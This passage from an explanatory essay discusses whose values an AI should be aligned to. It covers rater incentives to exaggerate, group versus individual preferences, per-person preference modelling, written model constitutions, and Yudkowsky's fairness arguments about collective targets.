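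Finally, people in a group have a reason to exaggerate that a sole user lacks, since a sole user has nobody to outvote. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third rater is honest, the average is 5. If they give it 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what they want. Using the median would remove the incentive here, but theorems from the 1970s show that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

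### Does a group add a new kind of problem?

Thomas Cederborg argued in 2025 that groups and individuals are different kinds of thing, so a good way of serving one person may not work for a group. For example, each of the 23 people has a definite favourite, so an AI can be wrong about what that person prefers. The group has no favourite until someone chooses a voting rule, so before then there may be no correct answer about what the group prefers.

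The distinction between a person and a group is less sharp when the person's preferences are muddled. If a woman is choosing a flat and her criteria rank the options in a cycle, she may have no favourite until she decides how to weigh those criteria. But she has the authority to decide, and no member of a group has the same authority to decide for everyone else.

Also in 2025, Aran Nayebi modeled alignment as a task in which several agents, including humans and AIs, exchange information to reach approximate agreement about a list of objectives. Nayebi proved lower bounds on how much communication this can take, and the bounds grow with the number of objectives and the number of agents. Faster computers don't lower these bounds, because the agents still have to exchange the information.

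Replacing humanity with one person reduces the number of agents from billions to two, the person and the AI, but it doesn't reduce the number of objectives. If one person already cares about hundreds of things, the AI still needs the communication required to cover them. Lower bounds of this kind also describe hard cases. If people share most of their values, an AI can learn much about one person from another and could need far less communication than in the worst case.

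### One AI that learns about people separately

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of Conitzer's co-authors, favours a middle course, in which a single AI learns many people's preferences separately. The AI can then serve many people without having to find one set of values that fits everyone.

Conitzer and colleagues sketch how this could work for a chatbot. Developers train one model to predict how a person with particular characteristics would rate any answer. They then choose a representative sample of the population's characteristics, predict each simulated person's rating, and combine the ratings with a rule they have chosen openly. In ordinary reward training, the combining rule is a side effect of the mathematics, and few of the people it affects know it exists.

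If people mostly share their values, a cheap hard drive could hold everyone's individual additions to the shared core. Accuracy is a bigger concern than storage, because current models of individuals capture only a small part of what distinguishes one person from another. The errors would harm people with rare values most, since a model with little information about them would predict that they resemble everyone else.

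If an AI learns each person's values separately, somebody still has to decide how to combine them, even if that only means choosing the weights in a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. But that choice is explicit, so the public can debate the weights, and developers can change them without asking everybody for new ratings.

### Written specifications

In practice, AI companies also train their models to follow written documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to criticise answers and judge which of two is better.

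A written specification is something like a treaty that a company drafts on other people's behalf, not one person's value system or humanity's. The first constitution's creators said they had chosen its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research. Conitzer and colleagues want a more principled process and point to later work at Anthropic and OpenAI on collecting views from the public. Even with public input, the companies still decide whom to ask, how to merge the replies and what to do when people disagree. As Halpern and colleagues observe, a constitution is itself the product of aggregation, and someone has to use discretion when its principles conflict.

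These documents are short for what they have to cover. A text of 20,000 words takes about a million bits to store without compression, about as much as one person in the invented populations. It can be that short because the language model that processes it already encodes what "honest" and "harmful" usually mean, so its length is evidence only about K(target | language model).

Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the principles in a specification as voters. An AI would rate an answer separately for honesty, kindness, privacy and so on, then combine the ratings. This makes a specification much like a person with several criteria, so it also needs a rule for when they conflict.

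A specification can also combine individual and collective targets. For example, it might require an AI to follow its user's wishes about style, plans and personal priorities, but to refuse requests that would seriously harm others. The AI then needs detailed knowledge of one person and much rougher knowledge of what everyone else would object to. That is probably easier than learning humanity's full preferences, at least while the AI's actions mainly affect its user.

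### An easy target can be an unfair one

If developers chose the person whose values were easiest to describe, they might choose a fanatic. A man who cares only about covering the world in golf courses has fewer conflicts to resolve than someone who cares about family, justice, music and the sea, but that gives nobody else a reason to want the world he wants.

Even a thoughtful and generous person has no obvious right to decide for everyone. Yudkowsky calls AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He asks what a programmer would want to advise terrorists who were building a superintelligent AI. The programmer can't expect them to adopt his values, but might persuade them to include everybody's. The programmer should then follow the same advice. A target that includes everybody also gives people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

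Choosing only the wisest people doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to define wisdom. In Yudkowsky's view, programmers who write in their own definition would be taking over the world by proxy.

Yudkowsky also rejects starting with an AI that gives each person a separate wish. The programmers would have to set rules about how the wishes interact and who counts as a person, and might never be able to correct them. Infants are a difficult case, since a baby's wishes may not include growing into an adult. Humanity could begin with a collective process and later choose to give individuals full control, but he thinks it couldn't switch from individual control to a collective process.

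Collective targets can be unjust too. Yudkowsky acknowledges that 80% of extrapolated people might vote to exclude the other 20%. He considers having a person review the result before the AI acts, with the power to switch it off. But he doesn't want programmers to write in a list of rights, because they would probably get some wrong. Someone who believes in inalienable rights could reply that this caution puts the minority at risk to protect the majority from the programmers' mistakes.

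Another way to treat people equally is to pick one person at random, with equal chances for all, and follow that person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of one that gives people no reason to lie about their preferences. Random dictatorship keeps the technical advantages of a single target, but everyone else has to live with the chosen person's wishes. That may be acceptable for the style of a chatbot's next answer but intolerable for decisions about humanity's future.

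Giving each person or group its own AI would avoid a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who disagree and go to different restaurants. They warn that, unlike the diners, the AIs may have to deal with each other and could come into conflict. Their owners would then need rules for settling disputes, which would again require combining different people's wishes.
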